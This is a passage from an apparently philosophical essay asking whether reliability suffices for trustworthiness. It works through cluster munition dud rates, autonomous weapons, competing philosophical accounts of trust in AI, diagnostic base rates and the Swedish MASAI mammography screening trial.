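| 14% | Army study, 2000 | 1,232 | 7,568 |

The disagreement continued when the United States considered sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* reported the Pentagon's assurance about the newer shells it was considering. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* put the dud rate for one such shell, the M864, at 20 per cent or more, based on the group's experience of clearing its bomblets. Each M864 holds 72 bomblets, so 100 shells would leave fewer than 170 duds at the Pentagon's rate and at least 1,440 at the clearance group's.

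The figures can differ this much without anyone having lied, because a reliability figure holds only for the conditions of the test, and those on battlefields are worse. The Congressional Research Service lists age, air temperature, soft or muddy ground, trees and damage after release among the things that affect whether a bomblet explodes.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines a bomblet that was widely thought to be the best available. Britain used the M85 in Iraq in 2003, and Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006. It has a fuze that sets it off on impact and a self-destruct mechanism meant to blow it up after a delay if the fuze fails. Most references put its failure rate below 1 per cent. At the three Lebanese sites with enough data for a firm conclusion, the researchers found rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. These estimates are conservative because they exclude cases in which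 a whole container failed to open properly.

The backup seemed promising on the assumption that it failed independently of the impact fuze. If the fuze and the self-destruct mechanism each failed 10 per cent of the time, both would then fail together only 1 per cent of the time. But the failures were not independent, because the same damage could stop a bomblet from arming and so prevent both mechanisms from working. Many of the duds had been damaged as they left the shell, by spinning too fast, or by hitting other bomblets. Testers also learned little about the backup from the usual tests, because they fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well and the backup is seldom needed.

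Some sources quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of only 0.06 per cent for the M85. The figure was this low because it defined failure more narrowly, leaving out unarmed duds. King and colleagues reject the distinction between armed and unarmed duds because, in sensitivity tests, forces like those of rough handling could arm an unarmed bomblet and then detonate it.

### The 1 per cent standard

In 2008 the Defense Department ruled that any cluster munition US forces used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of its bomblets unexploded, with no waivers. It reversed the rule in November 2017. The new policy let commanders use older munitions in extreme situations and set no date for replacing them. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent limit or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

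A separate law bars the United States from giving or selling others cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments", according to the Congressional Research Service, so a good result on hard ground alone should not be enough. The recipient must also agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and not in areas where civilians normally live. Congress evidently did not think a low failure rate made these weapons acceptable without a promise about their use. Basmaci and Chappell, in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, count at least seven times that President Biden waived the restriction to supply Ukraine.

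The United States is buying cluster shells again. Basmaci and Chappell report that in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, for a new shell called the XM1208. It scatters nine bomblets, which release around 1,200 tungsten-steel fragments. Common Dreams, citing the news site the Intercept, gives the intended dud rate as less than 1 per cent. If the shells achieve this in combat, 100 of them will leave fewer than nine duds, while 100 of the older shells would leave 176 even at a 2 per cent failure rate. But the Army has also looked for American factories that could make 30,000 shells a year. These would contain 270,000 bomblets, of which 2,700 would be duds at a 1 per cent failure rate.

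Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) disputes that any bomblet can have a failure rate as low as 1 per cent in combat, and argues that even this rate would be too high. At 1 per cent, the cluster munitions that fell on southern Lebanon in 2006 would still have left roughly 40,000 duds. The group also compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10 per cent of the warheads and bomblets fail, 500 missiles leave 50 duds in the single-warhead version and 47,500 in the cluster version. Two weapons with the same failure rate can therefore leave very different numbers of duds in a farmer's fields.

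### Who gains from fewer duds

A soldier who fires a cluster shell wants every bomblet to explode, because a dud does nothing to the target and may kill the soldier's own comrades as they advance. King and colleagues mention that some areas held so many duds that they earned the nickname "dudfields". A farmer who returns after the war also wants fewer duds, so a 1 per cent standard serves both the army's interest in effective ammunition and civilians' interest in safe land.

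A lower failure rate does nothing for someone under the shells. In the table, cutting the rate from 14 to 2 per cent turns 1,056 duds into explosions during the attack. A commander might respond by firing less. With a 2 per cent failure rate, 88 shells produce about as many explosions as 100 did before, and leave only about 155 duds. The farmer is then safer, while the people under fire face about the same danger as before. They may be the same people, since a villager under fire in August may be ploughing by the following spring.

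The United States has defended cluster munitions partly by comparing them with the alternatives. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have suggested that without them, most armies would fire more massed artillery and rockets, and the 2017 policy states that they may cause less collateral damage than weapons with a single warhead. That comparison matters, and a lower dud rate strengthens the case for cluster munitions. But a shell could do less harm than the alternatives in a given attack and still kill civilians whenever it worked.

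The Cluster Munition Coalition (2026), which campaigns against these weapons, recorded at least 1,063 casualties from them in 2025, 946 from attacks and 117 from duds. If every bomblet had exploded on landing, at most about 11 per cent of these casualties would have been avoided, and the extra explosions might have caused others. One year's figures may understate the harm from duds, which can injure people for decades after an attack, as they have in Laos. Still, much of the harm comes from bomblets that work. Welch (2026) observes in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, submitted for the US Senate's record, that bomblets that detonate "as designed" threaten both combatants and non-combatants over a large radius.

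Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) objects that many bomblets don't explode and that bomblets cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Better fuzes address only the first objection. During treaty negotiations in 2007 and 2008, some governments proposed banning only cluster munitions that lacked self-destruct mechanisms or failed too often. This came close to writing into law the claim that reliable performance is enough, with a maximum failure rate of perhaps 1 per cent. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which entered into force in 2010 and now has 112 member states, did not adopt such a threshold. Its exemptions depend instead on features such as whether a submunition can detect and engage a single target. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined, and Lithuania left in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

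A defender of the sufficiency claim can say, as with the television, that the function was defined too narrowly. If the function is "explode among enemy soldiers and spare everyone else", a bomblet that falls where soldiers and civilians are close together cannot perform it, however good its fuze. That fairly describes what is wrong with the bomblet, but the broader function comes from the principle of distinction in the laws of war, which requires armies to direct their attacks at military targets and not at civilians. Nobody could have derived that function from the fuze's test results.

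### Weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon has to make that distinction itself, because it identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator's intervention. It has to choose the right target as well as fire properly. Like the pistol, it can go wrong in two ways, by missing a legitimate target or by attacking something it should have left alone. To count the wrongful attacks, someone has to decide which targets are legitimate. That may be obvious when the target is a tank and very hard when it is a man running with something in his hands.

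Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that a good track record cannot give soldiers the trust they would need in an autonomous weapon. The slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* explain the reasoning in more detail, distinguishing "thin" from "thick" trust. Someone who thinly trusts a rifle or a truck knows what it will do because it has behaved predictably in familiar conditions. Soldiers need only this kind of trust in equipment. They need thick trust in one another, which means knowing *why* a comrade acts, because war keeps producing situations that training didn't cover. A soldier who knows what a comrade values can reasonably guess what the comrade will do in a situation neither has seen.

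An autonomous weapon fits neither pattern well. It has to adapt to be useful in changing conditions, which makes its behaviour harder to predict from its record. But soldiers cannot easily base their trust on its reasons instead, because it doesn't have human beliefs and desires. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for the near-future weapons they had in mind.

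Some arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose a weapon attacks no wrong targets in 1,000 independent trials. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because a weapon with that rate would complete 1,000 trials without an error about 5 per cent of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). In 10,000 real engagements, that rate could mean 30 attacks on the wrong people. The calculation also assumes that real engagements resemble the trials, but an enemy who learns how the weapon recognises its targets has a strong incentive to make them different.

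It is less clear that Roff and Danks have found something beyond reliability. A defender of the sufficiency claim can say that knowing the weapon's values would help soldiers predict what it will do in conditions where it has no record, so thick trust is just a better way of judging reliability over a wider range of conditions. If someone could somehow establish that the weapon would only ever attack legitimate targets, soldiers would seem to have little further need to know why. This reply seems right about prediction, but the soldier who releases the weapon also shares responsibility for whom it kills, and may want to be able to give a reason for a death as well as an error rate.

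The slides suggest three ways for soldiers to gain thick trust, and soldiers may need all three. Each weapon could have a specialised handler, as a military dog does. The comparison is helpful because a handler can't read a dog's mind either, but learns from long experience what will set it off. Whole units could also train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Finally, armies could change how they develop and buy such weapons so that everyone involved understands them. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a card for British defence project teams, cites a UK policy of November 2024 that reflects similar concerns, calling for qualified staff, systems that operators can understand and assessment throughout a system's life.

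Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members' trust in AI systems depends on regulatory oversight as well as technical specifications and perceived effectiveness. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, did not ban autonomous weapons, but it required both realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

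International regulators have mostly discussed human control too. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, finds the idea of relying on trust in the system "almost absent" from their discussions. They have made little progress on control either. In November 2026 the 128 member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its content and legal status open.

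A treaty might set a required error rate, but *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* expresses doubt that reliability can settle the whole question. It argues that an unreliable weapon should face limits on how, when and where an army may use it, but that this doesn't support a general conclusion about autonomous weapons.

### A weapon that never fails

Suppose engineers solved all these problems. The pistol never misfires or goes off by accident, every bomblet explodes on landing, and the autonomous weapon always hits the kind of target its commander described. Someone could then say that each weapon is trustworthy for its users, because trustworthiness is always *for* someone.

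Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, illustrate this view with a military drone that is trustworthy to the side it belongs to, "blue force", but not to the opposing side, "red force". They call an account "two-place" if it makes trustworthiness relative to particular people, and "three-place" if it also makes it relative to a task. A dentist, for example, may be trustworthy to fill a tooth but not to keep a secret. On such accounts, "the drone is trustworthy" is incomplete, much as "the pump is 90 per cent reliable" was.

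The relative view explains the cluster figures well. Reducing a shell's dud rate can make it more trustworthy for the soldier and the farmer but not for the person under fire. The view also implies that if an intruder grabs a householder's pistol, the pistol becomes trustworthy for the intruder and stops being so for the householder, although the pistol itself hasn't changed. This is odd but not fatal to the view, since a house can also become the tallest in the street because someone knocks down its neighbour. But it means that inspecting a weapon will never show whether it is trustworthy.

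A more serious difficulty is that trust and distrust may not apply to red force at all. Its soldiers don't rely on the drone for anything, and the drone has no commitment to them. So on Hawley's account they can neither trust nor distrust it, just as nobody can distrust the armed stranger in the lawless Wild West. Civilians don't rely on the drone either, but they are entitled to expect the army behind it to spare them, as the laws of war confirm. Calling the drone "not trustworthy for" both groups hides the fact that only the civilians have grounds for complaint.

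Smart and colleagues don't accept the relative view. They describe a terrorist who trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. If the car obeys, it looks trustworthy to the terrorist but not to the pedestrians. If it agrees but drives to the police station instead, it looks trustworthy to the pedestrians but not to the terrorist. They worry that the same reasoning could divide people along less acceptable lines, so that a national identity system might count as trustworthy for the rich but not for the poor. On their own account, something is trustworthy if it minimises the errors in what people expect when they depend on it, and trustworthy without qualification if it gives everyone's errors equal weight.

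This removes the favouritism but handles weapons badly. A car that agrees to the terrorist's plan and then goes to the police has created a false expectation, while one that agrees and carries out the attack has met the terrorist's expectation. The pedestrians' expectations count equally, and an attack would violate them. But if the terrorist announced the attack in advance, the pedestrians would no longer expect to be safe. Accurate expectations seem to be the wrong test here, for the same reason that viewers' resignation didn't make a spying television trustworthy.

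The terrorist's car makes it tempting to say that nothing deserves trust unless it serves acceptable ends. The perfect weapon would then be reliable but not trustworthy, and likewise a gang member who never lets the gang down. This would refute the sufficiency claim directly. It fits the car, but it gives strange results for the pistol. Two pistols from the same production line, one in a police officer's holster and one in a robber's pocket, would differ in trustworthiness, and the pistols themselves have no ends to compare. (Whether a weapon could have an excellence of its own, apart from its user's ends, is a further question.)

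Cluster munitions suit this view better, since their makers have built in the wide scatter that endangers civilians. But the condition has to cover methods and side effects as well as ends, because an army may fire a cluster shell for a lawful purpose, such as stopping a column of tanks, and critics object to what the shell does to other people. Someone must also judge what is acceptable, and governments do so inconsistently. As Basmaci and Chappell point out, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, called Iran's cluster munitions "inherently indiscriminate" after his own government had signed its contract for the XM1208. He may still be right about the weapon, but his government's inconsistency suggests that an army's label of "trustworthy" should carry little weight with the people its weapons endanger.

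A third possibility is to ask only whether the people who make and use the weapon are trustworthy, and not whether the weapon is. This is the most natural view of the pistol. It also agrees with the American transfer law, which requires a promise from the recipient, and with *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, which counts the purpose of military AI and the organisation around it among the things people need to trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds that defence personnel, the public and allies all have to give their trust.

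But good people can make and use a bad weapon. King and colleagues found that the M85's makers had designed it carefully and built it to a high standard, but about one in ten still failed in Lebanon. A farmer who finds one needs to know about the bomblet itself, because the good character of the soldiers who fired it would not make the ground safer, and they may have left long ago.

This answer is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. An officer who fires a pistol chooses the target at that moment, and people can judge that choice. With an autonomous weapon, engineers and commanders make much of the choice earlier, when they decide what the machine will treat as a target, and they may never learn whom it attacked. Roff and Danks describe such weapons as "not mere tools, but not moral agents". People must still bear the responsibility, but judging them now requires examining the weapon, because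 their decisions about whom to kill are partly built into its design.

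## A cancer-detecting AI with a flaw in its design

A program that looks for cancer is easier to judge than a weapon because almost everyone wants it to flag tumours and not healthy people. Simion and Kelp use such a program to argue that a machine can do exactly what its design specifies and still not deserve trust. Their diagnostic AI has a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours, though its code implements the design perfectly. If the required function is whatever the design specifies, R(t) could be arbitrarily close to 1.

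Hospitals still shouldn't use the program, and a rival that does recognise common tumours is more trustworthy. So reliably meeting the maker's specification is not enough to make a technology trustworthy. The example of the television that reported on its owners also suggests this, but its maker wanted something the owners didn't. In the cancer example nobody meant any harm, and the specification left out common tumours.

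### Commitments and designs

Hawley's account says that trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, and it seems a natural way to explain what is wrong with the flawed program. Simion and Kelp consider a version of it on which a diagnostic AI's commitments come from its design. On that version, the flawed program has met all its commitments, so it is exactly as trustworthy as its rival. They also imagine a worse program, designed with a line that makes it crash whenever it encounters a common tumour. By the same reasoning, that program would meet a commitment every time it crashed.

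Hawley answers a similar problem about people by arguing that taking on a role can bring "meta-commitments", which are commitments to take on further commitments. A babysitter, for example, is committed to calling an ambulance in an emergency even without having promised to. Perhaps a program likewise becomes committed to recognising common tumours just by being a cancer-detecting AI. Simion and Kelp reply that this leaves the source of the commitment unexplained, since design plans exist only for particular products and not for cancer-detecting AI in general.

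Someone who likes Hawley's account might look for the commitment in the sales brochure instead. A company that sells a program for "cancer detection" has told hospitals that the program detects cancer, so a hospital that bought the flawed one seems to have a fair complaint. But the commitment would then belong to the company, and it would explain what the company did wrong without explaining what is wrong with the program.

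### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp's own account starts with trustworthiness for a single task. A person or thing is maximally trustworthy to do X if it has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil its obligations to do X. Real people and machines fall short of this, but the closer they come, the more trustworthy they are to do X.

When we call something "trustworthy" without specifying a degree, we mean that it is close enough to maximally trustworthy. As with George the babysitter, the context of the conversation determines which tasks matter (breadth) and how strong the disposition must be for each (depth). So a radiologist choosing software for a national screening programme and a researcher sorting old images for a study could disagree about whether the same software is trustworthy without either being wrong, much as people can disagree about whether a child is tall.

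The account also requires machines to have obligations, which it bases on their functions. Something can have an obligation of this kind without agreeing to it. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning. Simion and Kelp explain this "ought" by history. Hearts pumped blood in a person's ancestors, which kept them alive, and that is part of why hearts still exist. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's *etiological* function.

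Artefacts start out with a *design* function, which comes from what the maker intended and doesn't depend on success. Simion and Kelp point out that the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of artefacts with design functions. Successful artefacts usually acquire an etiological function as well. A kitchen knife's maker intended it to cut, but knives have also long benefited people by cutting, which helps explain why knives still exist.

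Design and etiological functions set different standards for working properly. A knife meets the design standard if it works as its designer intended, and the etiological standard if it works in a way that reliably leads to cutting in normal conditions. The two standards usually give the same result, but they give different results for the flawed diagnostic AI. Programs of its kind continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that cannot recognise common tumours is malfunctioning by the etiological standard, even if it works exactly as designed.

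When the two standards conflict, Simion and Kelp let the etiological one override the design one, because "reliable function fulfilment comes first in functional items" and following a bad design doesn't achieve it. They add that designers also put reliability first, since they copy a more reliable method into the next generation once someone discovers it.

The account can also explain why lists of requirements for trustworthy AI should vary. A program that scores people's creditworthiness probably ought to be explainable, because someone who has just lost a mortgage needs to know how to improve their score. Simion and Kelp think that a diagnostic AI owes patients less explanation, since laymen would understand little of it anyway. (A doctor deciding whether to operate might understand a good deal, so the answer may depend on who is asking.)

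The override rule seems right for the flawed program but is harder to apply to a similar one. Suppose a company deliberately builds a program to find only rare tumours, as a supplement for radiologists who will spot the common ones themselves. Its code could be identical to the flawed program's, yet it seems trustworthy for its job. Under the account, it counts as trustworthy only if it is classified as a rare-tumour detector rather than as a cancer-detecting AI in general. But only the company's intentions, or what it told the hospital, seem to justify that classification. History can therefore override the design only after the program has been classified, and the classification may itself depend on the design.

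### Is this more than reliability?

The etiological standard already includes the word "reliably", and Simion and Kelp's whole account resembles the engineers' definition of reliability. The required function in that definition corresponds to their function-based obligation, the given conditions to normal conditions, and the probability of success to a strong disposition. Simion and Kelp mainly add a rule for choosing the function.

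People can work out a technology's function from its history before they see how a particular product performs. This is an advantage, because widening the function of a television or a shell after a bad result could be used to defend any verdict. But on this account, two programs with the same obligations and equally strong dispositions to meet them must be equally trustworthy. The account therefore cannot produce a pair of technologies that match in function and reliability but differ in trustworthiness. If "required function" means the function whose standard overrides the others, reliability is enough for trustworthiness.

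Kelp and Simion's later paper, *Trustworthy AI* (2024), says that machines must do their tasks in the way that people designed or selected them to. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on one particular machine, and a cancer-detecting program learns to flag any image from that machine. The program might often be right, but it would be working in the wrong way. This may seem to be a separate failing from unreliability, but the etiological standard defines the right way as one that reliably gets results in normal conditions, and the shortcut stops working when the hospital moves the scanner. The fault is therefore still unreliability, and a test with images from several hospitals would reveal it.

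The other possible extra factor is the obligation itself. If a program literally owes it to patients to find their tumours, trusting it involves a normative expectation as well as a prediction. Kelp and Simion accept this, and are even willing to say that an AI could betray people if betrayal is just violating such an expectation. Whether trust in the program involves more than prediction therefore depends largely on whether functions create real obligations.

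### Choi's navigator

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi denies that having a function creates an obligation. Suppose a bioengineer creates a human being whose mind is set on devoting her whole life to navigating vehicles, and her skill at this has kept her alive. Her maker designed her to navigate, and her navigating explains why she still exists, yet she has no obligation to do it. Choi thinks a satellite navigation system is in a similar position, so its functions don't oblige it to do anything either.

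Choi then looks for a way to defend the link. If the system had something like a desire to navigate well, it would be rational for it to navigate, but that wouldn't make navigating obligatory. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require a robot to protect its own existence, and perhaps a machine must do its job to survive. But it is hard to say why a machine should have a duty to survive, and some machines would continue to exist even if they didn't work. A theory of virtue might say that a machine ought to exercise its central capacity to flourish. Choi points out that Simion and Kelp can't use this argument, because they reject virtue accounts of trustworthiness as too human-centred for machines.

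In response, Kelp and Simion deny that a thing with a function must always fulfil it. A navigation system guides no one if nobody installs it or if it is in a car that nobody drives, but it has not violated an obligation in either case. Its obligation is only to fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions.

This narrows the claim without fully dealing with the navigator, who may still refuse to navigate even in a working car on an ordinary road. A better answer would distinguish two uses of "ought". To say that a heart ought to beat at a certain rate means that it is a bad heart if it doesn't, while to say that a doctor ought to tell a patient the truth means that the doctor has a duty to. The navigator can have duties, but nobody acquires a duty merely because someone made them for a purpose. The navigation system can only be a good or bad navigation system. Kelp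 and Simion's phrase "what ought to be the case" fits this reading well. But on this reading a machine's "obligation" is a standard of working well, much like Nickel's "supposed to", and talk of betrayal then seems out of place.

Choi also raises an objection about good actions that go beyond duty. Device A has an obligation to navigate, while device B has none but navigates just as dependably. B seems at least as trustworthy as A, although on Kelp and Simion's account it has no relevant obligation to meet. Kelp and Simion answer that, on most philosophical views of such actions, there is some kind of obligation to perform them. They also compare two nurseries with equally good records, one of which gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents may prefer that nursery without thinking it more trustworthy. They might think it more trustworthy if it served healthier food, but nurseries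 already have an obligation to feed children well.

The example of the nurseries is a good reply to Choi about people, but a case from medical software seems to support Choi. Suppose a mammography program turned out to be excellent at spotting signs of heart disease, though nobody designed it to do that and hospitals kept it for other reasons. On the obligation account, the program would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy at spotting these signs. A cardiologist would probably find that answer unhelpful and want to know how often the program was right.

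(J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup have raised a different problem, about systems whose functions are themselves harmful, for which a video recommender is the better example.)

### Trusting the whole network

The philosopher Fei Song defends the goodwill account that Simion and Kelp reject. Song (2024) explains in *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* that the case for a less human-centred account rests on the fact that current AI systems have no goodwill or virtues. Her alternative looks for goodwill in the people who belong to the same network as the AI system. According to Kelp and Simion's summary, she holds that we can and should trust the network if the parts capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable.

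This matches how hospitals use diagnostic software. A woman who goes for a mammogram depends on the software, the company that maintains it, a radiographer, one or more radiologists and the people who run the screening programme. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes trustworthiness to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, rather than to the artefact alone.

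Kelp and Simion object that if trust requires the possibility of betrayal, Song must say that networks can betray people, which seems no more or less plausible than betrayal by an AI. Their stronger objection is that a network can treat a group unfairly even though everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. For example, a screening programme with kind staff and accurate software might offer appointments only during working hours, so that women who cannot take time off miss out. Under Song's conditions, those women should trust the programme. She could add a requirement that the network as a whole be fair, but goodwill and reliability would then no longer be sufficient. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) have since rethought the network account in *Beyond the algorithm*, using thresholds and several dimensions of assessment.

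Kelp and Simion also give a practical reason for wanting a theory on which AI itself can be trustworthy. Some AI systems are much better than human doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients who don't trust them may be harmed by refusing to rely on them. That is a reason to tell patients how good the systems are, but it doesn't settle what "trustworthy" means, since a theory could be useful to a public health campaign and still be false.

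### What a positive result means

Whatever the right theory, a hospital needs evidence that its software works, and this evidence is easy to misread. Doctors describe a test with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither figure tells a patient how likely she is to have cancer after a positive result. That also depends on how common cancer is among the people tested. With *p* for that proportion:

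chance that a positive result is right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A hypothetical program with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity tests 20,000 people in two groups. In one group, 0.5 per cent have cancer, as might happen in general screening. In the other, 10 per cent do, perhaps because doctors referred people with symptoms.

| | 0.5% have cancer | 10% have cancer |
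|---|---:|---:|
| People with cancer | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 995 | 900 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 8% | 67% |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 1 in 1,892 | 1 in 87 |

The software is the same in both columns. In screening, about eleven out of twelve people with a positive result don't have cancer, so a positive result should lead to further tests, not surgery. A negative result is much more reassuring in screening than in the clinic.

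Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. The program correctly classifies 18,995 people in the screening group, or about 95 per cent. A useless program that labelled everyone healthy would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Anyone who hopes that a "sufficiently accurate" model will be trustworthy has to say which errors matter most, as with the pistol that could misfire or go off by accident.

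An AI's sensitivity can depend on which kinds of tumour its patients have. Suppose the flawed AI finds 90 per cent of rare tumours and no common ones. A test at a specialist hospital that sees only rare tumours would measure its sensitivity as 90 per cent. In a screening programme where four out of five tumours are common, its sensitivity would be 18 per cent.

### The MASAI trial

A better way to judge such software is to see what happens to patients when hospitals use it. Researchers did this in Sweden's national breast screening programme with the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

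The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, whatever its score.

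The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is a good measure of what a screening method misses. The number of cancers it finds is less informative, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Counting interval cancers should also expose the flawed AI, since many of the common tumours it overlooked would turn up later.

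HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The other results also favoured the AI-supported method:

- Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, and earlier results had shown 29 per cent more cancers detected at screening (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*).
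- The rate of false positives was not higher (ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*).
- There were 16 per cent fewer invasive interval cancers (Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).
- There were 21 per cent fewer large tumours among the interval cancers, and 27 per cent fewer of the generally more aggressive subtypes (AusDoc).

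The researchers designed the study as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Several headlines reported that AI had cut interval cancers by 12 per cent, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates correspond to roughly 93 and 82 interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more about two times in five. The safer conclusion is that the new method misses no more cancers than the old one, to within that margin, and needs far less of radiologists' time, which is still an impressive result.

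The trial also compared two ways of organising people and software, rather than a program with a doctor. Its figures measure how well the software works when Swedish radiologists read every mammogram after it, so they would not justify letting the software clear patients by itself. In this respect, Song seems right that the network is the thing to assess, even if one doubts that goodwill is what makes it trustworthy.

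### Reliability without opening the box

The radiologists in such a trial don't need to know how the software arrives at its scores. Many people think doctors should rely on an AI only if someone can explain how it works. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) set out an alternative called computational reliabilism, which Durán first developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that people can be justified in believing an AI's outputs if the process that produces them is reliable, whether or not anyone understands how it works. A process is reliable if it produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not, so it may make occasional mistakes.

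Part of their case against depending on explanations is that it leads to a regress. Engineers usually explain a complex model with a simpler program that approximates it. But that program could also be biased or wrong, so someone would have to check it with another, and so on. At some point people have to accept a program because it has proved reliable, and they could have accepted the original model for the same reason.

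The evidence comes from three kinds of indicator: technical performance (including error rates, data quality and whether the tests suit the purpose), how well the system draws on established science, and whether its results survive criticism from other experts. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system whose output pointed to baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. The dispute left people better justified in using the output because they knew where it might not apply.

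"More often than not" is too low a standard for medicine. The program that calls everyone healthy would easily meet it, unless one denies that its outputs have any scientific value. Durán and Pozzi themselves raise the case of a generally reliable AI that tells one cancer patient that they are healthy. Doctors then have to decide whether they are still entitled to rely on it. A program with 90 per cent sensitivity will miss about one cancer in ten, so one miss is very weak evidence about its overall reliability. They should ask what kind of tumour it missed. If it was a large, ordinary one that any trainee would have seen, the miss may be the first sign of a flaw like the one in Simion and Kelp's example.

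They also worry that researchers seldom have all the relevant indicators and so can give too much weight to the few they have. For example, researchers might rely too heavily on a low error rate measured on a poorly chosen set of images.

Durán and Pozzi don't think reliability is enough to make a technology trustworthy. They describe a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95 per cent accuracy. They call it reliable but say nobody could trust its outputs, because a judge who sentenced people for the shape of their noses would violate their rights. Base rates cast doubt on its reliability. If one person in 200 were a criminal, and the network had 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be innocent. But their objection would also apply to a more accurate network, because a court is supposed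 to establish what someone did, and a face is not evidence of that, even if it is a good predictor.

### What a patient can expect from a doctor

Joshua Hatherley agrees that reliability isn't enough, and concludes in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. He contrasts his burglar, Stan, who relies on someone without trusting them, with Brendan, who both relies on and trusts his doctor. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and Dr Smith has supported him for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, Brendan makes an appointment, confident that Dr Smith will be able to help.

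Hatherley gives two reasons why an AI could not take Dr Smith's place in this relationship. The first is that an AI has no motives, so it cannot act for Brendan's sake. Hatherley quotes Russell Hardin's remark that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one that served his interests. The second is that an AI cannot bear responsibility. If it misses a cancer and the patient dies, people may blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, but blaming the AI would make no sense.

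His practical worry is that AI could take over doctors' authority. A stethoscope doesn't threaten patients' trust in doctors, because the doctor interprets what it picks up. But if an AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. Patients' most important decisions will then depend on something they cannot trust, and their relationships with doctors may become shallower.

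This argument against the claim that reliable performance is enough has the same weakness as Holton's climber, because it compares a person with a machine. One can accept that a good doctor offers more than accurate diagnoses and still think that a machine needs only accuracy to be trustworthy. The worry about authority is more convincing. In the AI-supported half of the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every woman's mammogram, but most mammograms had one reader instead of two, and a health service short of staff will be tempted to reduce the radiologists' role further.

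Hatherley's point about responsibility also suggests a closer comparison, between two hypothetical screening programmes that use the same software and each find 90 of every 100 cancers. In one, when a missed cancer comes to light, a doctor re-examines the old mammogram, tells the patient what went wrong and reports the error to the manufacturer. In the other, nobody checks the old mammogram. The programmes have the same function and are currently equally reliable, but only the first seems to deserve patients' trust.

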